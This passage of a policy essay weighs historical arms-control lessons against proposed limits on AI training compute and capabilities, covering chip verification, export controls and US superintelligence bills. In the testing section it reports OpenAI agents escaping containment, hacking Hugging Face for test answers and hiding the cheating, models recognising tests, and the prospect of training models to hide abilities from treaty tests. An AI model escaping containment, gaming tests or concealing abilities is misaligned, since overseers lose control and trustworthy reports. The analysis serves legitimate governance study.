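They classified 24 technologies this way and found that states had reached only one agreement in the dead zone, the germ weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspections could have shown what each spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about American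 satellites.

Nuclear plants are equally hard to judge from outside, since the same machines make fuel for reactors and for bombs. But the plants have few uses, and a state can open them to inspectors without exposing its army. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they raised no wider military fear. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

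The classification has weak points. Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves. States may never have much wanted to limit some technologies in the dead zone, such as motor vehicles. The coding also tracks formal agreements, but states can hold back without one. The superpowers failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons, yet Scharre and Lamberth count their unwritten restraint as a success. The two theories also explain missile limits slightly differently. Coe and Vaynman credit the first limits on launchers to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad.

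Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and recommend rules on how states use such technologies instead of limits on having them. That advice is hard to reconcile with the count above, in which rules about targets and methods did worst. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the theory for AI in general but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be an exception, because it would need enormous data centres that others could see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded.

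### Do states only sign what costs them little?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised the strongest objection to all such tallies in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Scholars had noticed that states obey most treaties even without enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it makes members act very differently from how they otherwise would, and argued that deep treaties need enforcement because they give members more reason to cheat.

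A made-up example shows how much the choice of which restrictions to sign can distort the record of compliance. Suppose governments consider 100 restrictions, of which 50 are easy to obey and 50 are hard. They sign 45 of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, then keep 95 per cent of the easy ones they signed but only 40 per cent of the hard ones. Overall, they keep about 90 per cent of the restrictions they signed, but using that figure to predict whether they will keep a hard one would more than double the true rate.

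NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. It adds that Washington usually hesitates to act on an opponent's cheating, for fear of harming the arms control process, and keeps obeying an agreement long after the other side has stopped. The Soviet germ weapons programme fits that description well. But the United States did leave the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of cheating, and Soviet leaders dismantled the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk after American complaints.

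The objection does not apply to every success. The naval powers scrapped battleships that their admirals prized. Britain kept expanding bullets out of the Boer War but later used them in Somaliland. The superpowers gave up most of their missile defences for thirty years, even though both had been developing them.

Selection also distorts the comparison between kinds of restriction. Watts notes that once armies have widely deployed a weapon, states may accept limits on its use but rarely a ban. Rules on use therefore tend to cover more desirable weapons than bans do, which must explain some of the poor record of those rules. Land mines are a clear example, since the largest military powers accepted only the rule on use, leaving the ban to states that could more easily comply.

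Comparisons of the same weapon under different rules, such as gas under the bans of 1899 and 1925, avoid some of this problem, though armies learned a lot about gas between the two. A stronger test compares how one state used the same weapon, under the same rule, against different enemies. Italy used gas against Ethiopia but not against Britain, and Germany bombed Warsaw before it bombed London.

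### Would general principles serve better?

In *Controlling Prohibited Weapons and the Illegal Use of Permitted Weapons* (1983), the American law professor Jordan Paust argued against relying on specific bans, concluding that general principles work better if governments make real efforts to implement them. The main principles are that armies must not attack civilians, use weapons that strike civilians and soldiers alike, or cause needless suffering.

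Paust's main evidence was that the rule against attacking civilians recovered. It had partly lapsed between the First World War and the 1950s, and states then rebuilt it through military manuals, a United Nations resolution in 1968 and the Geneva protocols of 1977. Specific treaties on nuclear weapons, meanwhile, covered Antarctica, Latin America, outer space and the seabed, but left most cities as targets. Paust also warned that a ban that exists only on paper can do harm by letting people believe they have solved the problem.

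The risk of substitution supports this argument to some extent. A general rule against needless suffering covers a tumbling bullet as well as an expanding one, so it is harder to design around than a ban on expanding bullets alone. But states seldom agree on what such a rule means. Watts finds that every state accepts the principles, but that their vagueness has greatly limited their effect. Watts also traces a dispute about the rule on suffering to a single phrase. An 1874 text forbade weapons "calculated to" cause needless suffering, while the 1899 English version forbade those "of a nature to" cause it. The first wording covers only suffering that the designers intended.

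Paust's condition, real implementation, also explains much of why some restrictions held, since almost any rule works better when it is enforced. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with its broad definition and its inspectors, comes closest to what Paust wanted, though it covers only one class of weapon. Its record is much better than that of the rule on excessive harm to civilians, which lets the attacker judge what is excessive.

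### Five conditions

The studies point to five conditions that favour restraint. The table below rates ten cases from the earlier sections on each. The ratings are rough judgements, and "few states needed" means that only a few states could have ruined the restriction by refusing it.

| Restriction | Little to give up? | Clear line? | Breaches visible? | Few states needed? | Reply feared? | Outcome |
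|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Held |
| Gas between major powers, 1939–45 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held for 14 years |
| Soviet and American launchers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held, with gaps |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Held so far |
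| Gas shells, 1915 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Failed |
| Submarines against merchant ships | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Failed |
| Bombing of cities, 1939–40 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed within a year |
| Owning germ weapons (Soviet Union) | No | No | No | No | No | Failed |
| Land mines (Russia's neighbours) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly abandoned |

The best predictor is how much states had to give up, which was little if the weapon had low military value or they had a good substitute. This condition separates the two halves of the table completely, and Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all put military value first. The fit is suspiciously good, though, because anyone who judges a weapon's value today already knows whether the restriction held. Gas looked valuable in the spring of 1915 and much less so by 1939. The safest evidence is what officers said before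 the outcome was known, and they said they wanted expanding bullets. A weapon's value can also change after states sign, so this condition helps to predict when a restriction will break. Finland gave up its anti-personnel mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and left the ban once that changed.

Moderate evidence suggests that a clear line helps a restriction hold. "No gas" gave governments one obvious place to stop, as Schelling argued, and the bombing rules did not. But the submarine rule was also clear, and so is the mine ban. A clear line seems to help states keep a rule they already want to keep, mainly by preventing misunderstandings. Drafters can create some of this clarity. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mine and cluster munition treaties open with a flat promise and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. They also think a ban on a new technology lasts better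 if it refers to the weapon's purpose rather than to technical details, which go out of date.

Whether others can see a breach matters most for restrictions on what states build and store in peacetime. Secret laboratories ruined the ban on owning germ weapons, while limits on battleships and missile silos worked because other states could count them. These peacetime restrictions also provide the best evidence for the theories of Coe and Vaynman and of Vaynman and Volpe. Visibility hardly matters for restrictions on attacks in war, because almost everyone notices when a city burns or a ship sinks. The visibility ratings in the table therefore do not separate the successes from the failures.

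The number of states in an agreement matters most when they have to divide up a total, because each new party reopens everyone's share. The missile limits were possible because they had only two parties, and the naval limits because they had only five. A sixth or seventh naval power with its own demands might have prevented a deal. The number matters less when all the states give up the same thing, unless they want it badly. The bans on gas and on expanding bullets have many members and have mostly held.

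Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation for why some restrictions held, because the same governments behaved differently towards different enemies under the same law. Scharre and Lamberth think it matters more than a treaty's legal force, which they find makes little or no difference. The retaliation need not involve the same weapon, since fear of American entry restrained German submarines for almost two years. But this fear protects only those who can hit back or have a strong ally. It did not protect Ethiopians in 1935 or Syrians in rebel-held towns. Retaliation can also drive escalation, as it did in 1940.

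## Would states keep a limit on computing power for AI?

The United States and China could probably keep a cap on the largest AI training runs for a few years if both wanted one, but it is much less likely that a fixed cap would go on limiting what AI systems can do. Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust the numbers inside it repeatedly until it predicts text or solves problems well. The largest runs take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. A cap on this computing power, usually called "compute", restricts an input as a substitute for limiting capability directly.

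### What makes compute countable

Software and ideas cross borders as files or in people's heads, but advanced chips are physical objects that few firms can make. A handful of companies, led by Nvidia in the United States, design them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Tens of thousands of chips go into data centres that use as much electricity as a town and that satellites can photograph. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory, because the supply chain is narrow and a secret data centre may be hard to find.

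Chips resemble in some ways the missile silos and enriched uranium that earlier treaties counted, but they have far more uses. The same chip can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, so an inspector cannot tell from a chip count whether anyone has broken a cap on training. Physics also sets a rough minimum for the uranium in a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the operations needed to train a capable AI model, and the number needed has been falling. A trained model is a file, so a government that dismantles its chips after a forbidden training run still has the model, as does anyone who has copied it.

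### Where the proposals draw the line

The 2025 draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored building. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the forbidden total. The drafters set the limits this low to halt the development of more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, probably took about twenty times the permitted amount.

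Other proposals set higher thresholds. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed could reach the training threshold in about 28 hours. They want a worldwide register that follows each chip from the factory to its user, identity checks on buyers, quotas on production, and chips that stop working unless their owner keeps renewing a licence. They admit that some of these methods, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready.

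Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on compute to one based on dangerous capabilities because tests can only detect dangers that someone has thought of. Since better software will make any fixed cap obsolete, they propose a panel of experts who would lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with fewer operations. Similarly, the European Commission can change the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies, without a vote of the full parliament.

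A fixed threshold causes trouble even in domestic law. In October 2026 a bill circulating in Washington classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. The investor David Sacks, worried about start-ups, complained that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. In a treaty, a fixed threshold would likewise cover more and more countries over time.

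### How inspectors would check a cap

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe a system in which each state would declare how it had used its large data centres. Inspectors would have to establish that the declarations were true, that they accounted for every chip in the known data centres, and that there were no hidden data centres. The study covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which excludes ordinary research.

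Inspectors would first locate the chips. Governments would declare what they had, and monitoring at the factories would help check those declarations. Inspectors would then visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. Scher and Thiergart think this could start at once if governments let inspectors in. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answered signals from servers around the world. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds would place the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere.

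Next, inspectors would rule out sites too small for a forbidden run. This has become harder because engineers are learning to train one model across many sites, and several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. A state that wanted to cheat would probably split the work this way, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites too.

At the sites that remained, operators would log what their chips had done, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million of them at full speed, or 3 per cent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the year's use, or more than 99.7 per cent with a cap of 10²⁵. Real runs use chips well below full speed, so the share that could safely go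 unexplained might be two or three times as large.

Inspectors could check the logs by rerunning samples of the recorded work, or by comparing the logs with the site's power use and the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest making some checks unnecessary by keeping a site's chips in groups of 128 with slow connections between groups. Such a site could serve customers but could hardly train a large model, because chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could verify this arrangement by examining the cables, without seeing the code.

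| Method | What it could show | Readiness, as judged in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Any kind of breach, if someone talks | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret runs | In use, but other states can hardly check the evidence |
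| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot train a large model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Rerunning samples of logged work | The log is accurate | Research, and needs a site that both sides trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total use matches the log | Research |
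| Devices that read traffic between chips | The chips did only the declared work | Research, though one version might take under two years |

The verification methods that work today depend mostly on people. Baker and colleagues think that states determined to cheat could get around technical methods until research has advanced much further. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of technical methods need years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them.

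Governments may refuse that access because data centres hold some of the secrets they most want to protect. Someone who copies a finished model has stolen the result of the whole run. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, which is the reason for much of the technical research. If devices inside a data centre could report only whether the log was accurate, inspectors would not need to see models or code. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant did a similar job in the 1980s, but it only had to recognise one banned type of missile, while these devices would have to analyse software written by people trying to fool them.

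### The American chip controls

The largest attempt so far to control AI chips is American. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and it later extended the limits to other countries, partly to stop resale. China never agreed to these controls, so they resemble the limits on Germany after 1919 more than the naval or missile treaties. They provide evidence of how well governments can track chips, but little evidence of whether a state would keep a limit it had agreed to.

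Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. If one owner had them all in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in twelve days at full speed. The chips have probably gone to many buyers, but a country could use this kind of smuggling to break a cap on training.

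Chinese companies also found a lawful way around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The United States responded with a rule that, since 19 November 2026, has required companies to get a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). So the controls do slow China down, and foreign chips still mattered a great deal to Chinese developers four years after the controls began.

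China has been building its own chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, already uses Huawei's chips to handle substantial user traffic.

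Export controls on chips both help and hurt the prospects for a treaty. They keep most advanced chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart think would make an agreement easier because fewer governments would have to consent. Stewart also reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply, which gives Beijing a reason to want a settlement. But the controls also push China to build a separate supply chain, whose factories would be much harder for foreigners to monitor than Taiwan's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could sell China more chips if inspectors could verify how Chinese firms used them. This would give China something in return for complying, which the present controls do not.

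### The same model for fewer operations

The main weakness of any cap on compute is that developers keep learning to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continued, a developer could match today's models next year with a sixth of the operations. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

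| Years from now | Operations needed for an equally good model | H100s needed to train it in 90 days at full speed | What a run of 10²⁶ would be worth in today's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,900 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

A cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow 36 times as much effective computing power after two years as on the day of signing. To keep it equally strict, governments would have to halve it about every five months. American engineers took about five years to double the number of warheads in a fixed number of Minuteman silos, and that was enough to weaken the purpose of the launcher limits.

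New evidence from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggests that this drift is real. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A 2023 American executive order had required companies to report training runs above that size to the government. An international cap at the same size would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026.

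It is hard to estimate from outside how much compute a model took. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had thought that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the computing hardware behind it, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. A government trying to police a cap from abroad would face the same difficulty, although its spies might help.

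The disclosure led to an argument on the forum LessWrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their advances in training methods, on the assumption that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough. Nesov replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more than 10²⁶. He guesses that even with the latest methods, matching one of the top models of 2026 would still take about 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, such a cap would still restrict the most capable models, but only for about a year at the rate in the table.

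A second figure that people often quote is less relevant to a training cap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They measured the price of running a finished model, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. In January 2025 a 75 per cent score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost a 725th of that. A site too small to train a powerful model could therefore run a very large number of copies of one it had copied or stolen, and a cap on training would not prevent this.

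The sixfold rate might slow under a cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In his made-up example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. So some gains that developers found at huge scale would be worth less to someone secretly training a model on a few hundred chips.

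Research into better methods also needs compute to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a treaty that cut research compute by 90 per cent would slow progress to about 35 per cent of its former rate. The sixfold yearly gain would become roughly 1.9-fold, and after two years a fixed cap would allow 3.6 times as much as at the start instead of 36 times. AI agents now supply research labour too, and a tenfold increase in labour would more than cancel the cut, so the treaty would have to limit the agents as well.

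There is a case for limiting research as well as single training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a limit on the share of its chips that a company may use to make AI more capable. In its example, the share falls from 66 per cent to 20, and about half of the company's compute goes to serving customers. Companies would log and classify every job, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and submit to outside audits. Dean and Larsen think that with extra safeguards the error could stay near 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show whether a share had fallen from 66 to 20 per cent, but not to enforce a cap on single runs, because 6 per cent of a year's use at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide almost two runs of 10²⁶ operations.

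A limit on AI capabilities research has to define that research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition can match the work that improves AI, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that does improve it. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety research. Companies might accept auditors' judgements about what counts as safety research. Rival governments would be much more likely to suspect each other of passing off capabilities research as safety research, as the Soviet Union passed off its germ weapons work as medicine.

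Others would replace compute with a different measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thinks pretraining loss is better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from gains in efficiency.

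But loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. That would be a substitution like the shift from battleships to cruisers.

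### Applying the five conditions

How much a state would give up depends almost entirely on where governments set the cap. If they set it just above the largest current training run, states would give up nothing when they signed, as when the United States accepted a freeze on missile silos that it had already stopped building. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would require the United States and China to abandon what both treat as one of the most valuable technologies in the world. Very few of the restrictions in the historical record lasted when they demanded that much. Governments would accept such a cap only if they came to believe that the forbidden models would endanger their owners too, much as armies had learned by 1939 that gas would bring them no advantage.

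Unlike the naval treaties, a cap on the size of each training run would give every state the same number, so states would not have to negotiate shares. But the United States, which has far more compute than China, would be giving up an advantage that China does not yet have. A cap on each country's total number of chips, if set at present levels, would lock in China's inferiority. Washington would probably object to the first cap and Beijing to the second.

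The limit would be less clear than it looks, because negotiators would have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts towards the total, and whether a developer who continues training last year's model must include the operations already used. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue training older models. There is also nothing special about 10²⁶ operations, and a model trained with slightly more than the permitted amount looks exactly like one trained with slightly less, so a cap could become a focal point only if a treaty made it one.

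Breaches would be only partly visible, because satellites can detect large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing. Fear of retaliation would help to deter cheating, since a state that caught its rival could resume its own large training runs within weeks. But many people in both countries think that the first to build much more capable AI would gain a lasting advantage, and a state that expected to get there before its rival responded would not be deterred.

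Gains in efficiency make this worse, because smaller runs are harder to detect and could give a secret attempt a better chance of success. In the first example of Coe and Vaynman's model above, an 11 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success. If smaller runs raised that chance to three in ten, deterring it would take a 71 per cent chance of detection.

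For now, a cap would need only a few states to agree. The United States and China lead in AI, and a few others, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, control the supply of chips. A two-state agreement on the largest runs would look much like the early missile treaties and could plausibly last a few years. Governments would then have to choose between leaving the limit unchanged, which would be easy to obey but would restrain less each year, and lowering it, which would burden their own industries more and cover ever smaller clusters. If they lowered it, the figures in the table suggest that after two years they would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, which companies and universities in dozens of countries can afford. The United States and China could not police those on their own.

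## Would states keep a limit on what AI models can do?

The leading states would probably refuse a limit on what AI models can do today. If they accepted one, they would keep it only while each feared the technology at least as much as it feared falling behind. Such a limit would be the closest AI counterpart to abolishing bombers, because it would forbid an ability regardless of how developers achieved it. A cap on compute would serve the same purpose indirectly, by limiting the number of chips and operations.

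### Three lines a treaty could draw

"No gas" was a clear limit for rivals in war, but Scharre and Lamberth think "no AI" would not be. AI is a loose name for many kinds of software with countless civilian uses, so an army that promised not to use it would have to decide whether the promise covered its autopilots, translation programs and truck-repair scheduling software. Its enemy might decide differently, and neither could tell from a shell's flight whether such software had helped to aim it.

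A ban on superintelligence has the advantage that nobody has built one, so rivals would start from none, as Britain and Germany did with gas attacks on each other in 1939. But superintelligence, unlike the use of gas, has no obvious threshold. Models improve a little at a time, and the first to cross the line might look much like the one before it.

A rule of "no AI that builds better AI" would not even have the advantage of banning something no one does yet. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Developers would have to give up tools they already rely on. A treaty could instead forbid only research that AI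 does entirely by itself, but a company could get around that by keeping one employee to approve whatever its AI agents proposed.

### What American drafters have written

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their bill and a few other texts define superintelligence in quite different ways.

| Text | Which systems it describes |
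|---|---|
| The sponsors' summary of the 2026 bill | Match or exceed people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or would do so after an easy modification |
| The 2026 bill as introduced | Beat people in most domains or tasks |
| A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938 | Work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and might alter themselves to escape human control |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Vastly exceed people at nearly all mental tasks |

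The first row comes from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the second from Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), and the third from LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Some current models arguably already meet the sponsors' wording, while a model could go far beyond today's without meeting Katzke and Futerman's wording.

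The effect of a ban on models that beat people in "most domains" depends on who lists the domains. A model that beats people at 45 of 100 listed tasks would be legal, but if negotiators removed 15 tasks at which it fails, it would beat people at 45 of 85 and become illegal. Negotiators would also have to decide whether "people" means average workers or the best experts.

Another test in the Sanders-Casar bill avoids this counting by covering any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is closer to the harm the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a system has this ability.

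The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or use a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models have both abilities, so the ban would outlaw systems already in use. It adds that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that builds better AI, only once and never defines it.

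The criticism seems right about the wording. A court would judge the statute, not the press release, but "could lead to" excludes very little. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to stop frontier development. Their bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, according to Stan, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

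*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act with two other proposals for a new regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the rate discussed earlier, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth as many operations to train an equally good model.

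A limit on how fast AI models improve would not have to define where superintelligence begins, but it would need a scale for measuring capabilities. Anthropic's index of capabilities is one such scale, but it was designed by a company that the law would regulate. Between rival states, the limit would also raise the old arms control problem of how much each side is allowed. If one country's best model scored 140, another's scored 130, and both could gain ten points a year, the gap would never close, and the weaker country would resent it as Japan resented the naval ratio. If both had the same rising ceiling instead, the leader would have to wait while its rival caught up.

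### What a treaty would have to add

None of these bills is law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. American courts could impose its penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, on people and companies within their jurisdiction, but no court could impose them on the Chinese government or the Pentagon.

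Sanders and Casar want a worldwide ban. According to their summary, the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere, but the summary does not set out terms for a treaty. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary.

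A state can sometimes adopt a limit before others do, as the United States did when it renounced germ weapons, but the United States saw little use for those weapons. Domestic law would also matter under an AI treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the banned acts crimes at home, because international inspectors cannot arrest people.

A treaty would have to cover armies and intelligence agencies as well as companies, and it would need definitions that every party could accept. In the sponsors' summary, disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government." China would insist on the same protection for its own government, and might claim that a chatbot critical of the Communist Party was undermining that government.

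The parties would then need a way to verify each other's compliance and an agreed response to a breach. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's officials do that in its laboratories.

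### Testing for a forbidden ability

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. They often discover more later, when users write better instructions or connect the model to other software. A state could therefore break a limit on capability by accident. Scharre and Lamberth list the ability to comply as one condition for successful arms control, and they blame the failure of the submarine rules partly on states' inability to comply. A treaty could leave a safety margin by setting a lower limit, but it would then forbid more of the models that governments and companies want.

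A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. During a safety exercise in 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating. The exercise revealed a dangerous ability only because the agents used it.

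A government could also cheat. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to recognise a treaty's tests and hide restricted abilities during them.

The two governments would also have trouble agreeing on who writes the tests. Developers could train models to fail published questions, but if the questions were secret, each government would have to trust the examiners. The results would be sensitive, since inspectors who thoroughly tested whether a model can break into computers would learn which computers it can break into. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would apply to the tests as it does to inspections of data centres.

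### Secret models and copied files

Many of the most capable models may never reach the public. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. American officials have begun to respond, and a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If American lawmakers know so little about American models, Chinese officials presumably know even less about them, and American officials probably know less than Chinese officials about Chinese models.

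A rule that applies only at release would miss these models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The Sanders-Casar bill is stronger here because it also covers possession and internal use. But a state would find it much harder to discover a model on a rival's private servers than one on sale.

A ban on self-improving AI would be the hardest to check. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, developers could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress through better methods and data would not have to wait for factories to make more chips. The work could take place inside existing data centres, so satellite images would show nothing new. This weakens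 Katzke and Futerman's argument that rivals could spot a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres. Automated researchers would still need compute for their experiments, so inspectors inside the data centres might detect the work.

Some developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish leading models' weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further. The sponsors' summary covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which might include a published model well below it. A treaty would therefore have to restrict publication before any model reached that level, and countries whose companies rely on publishing would give up more than others.

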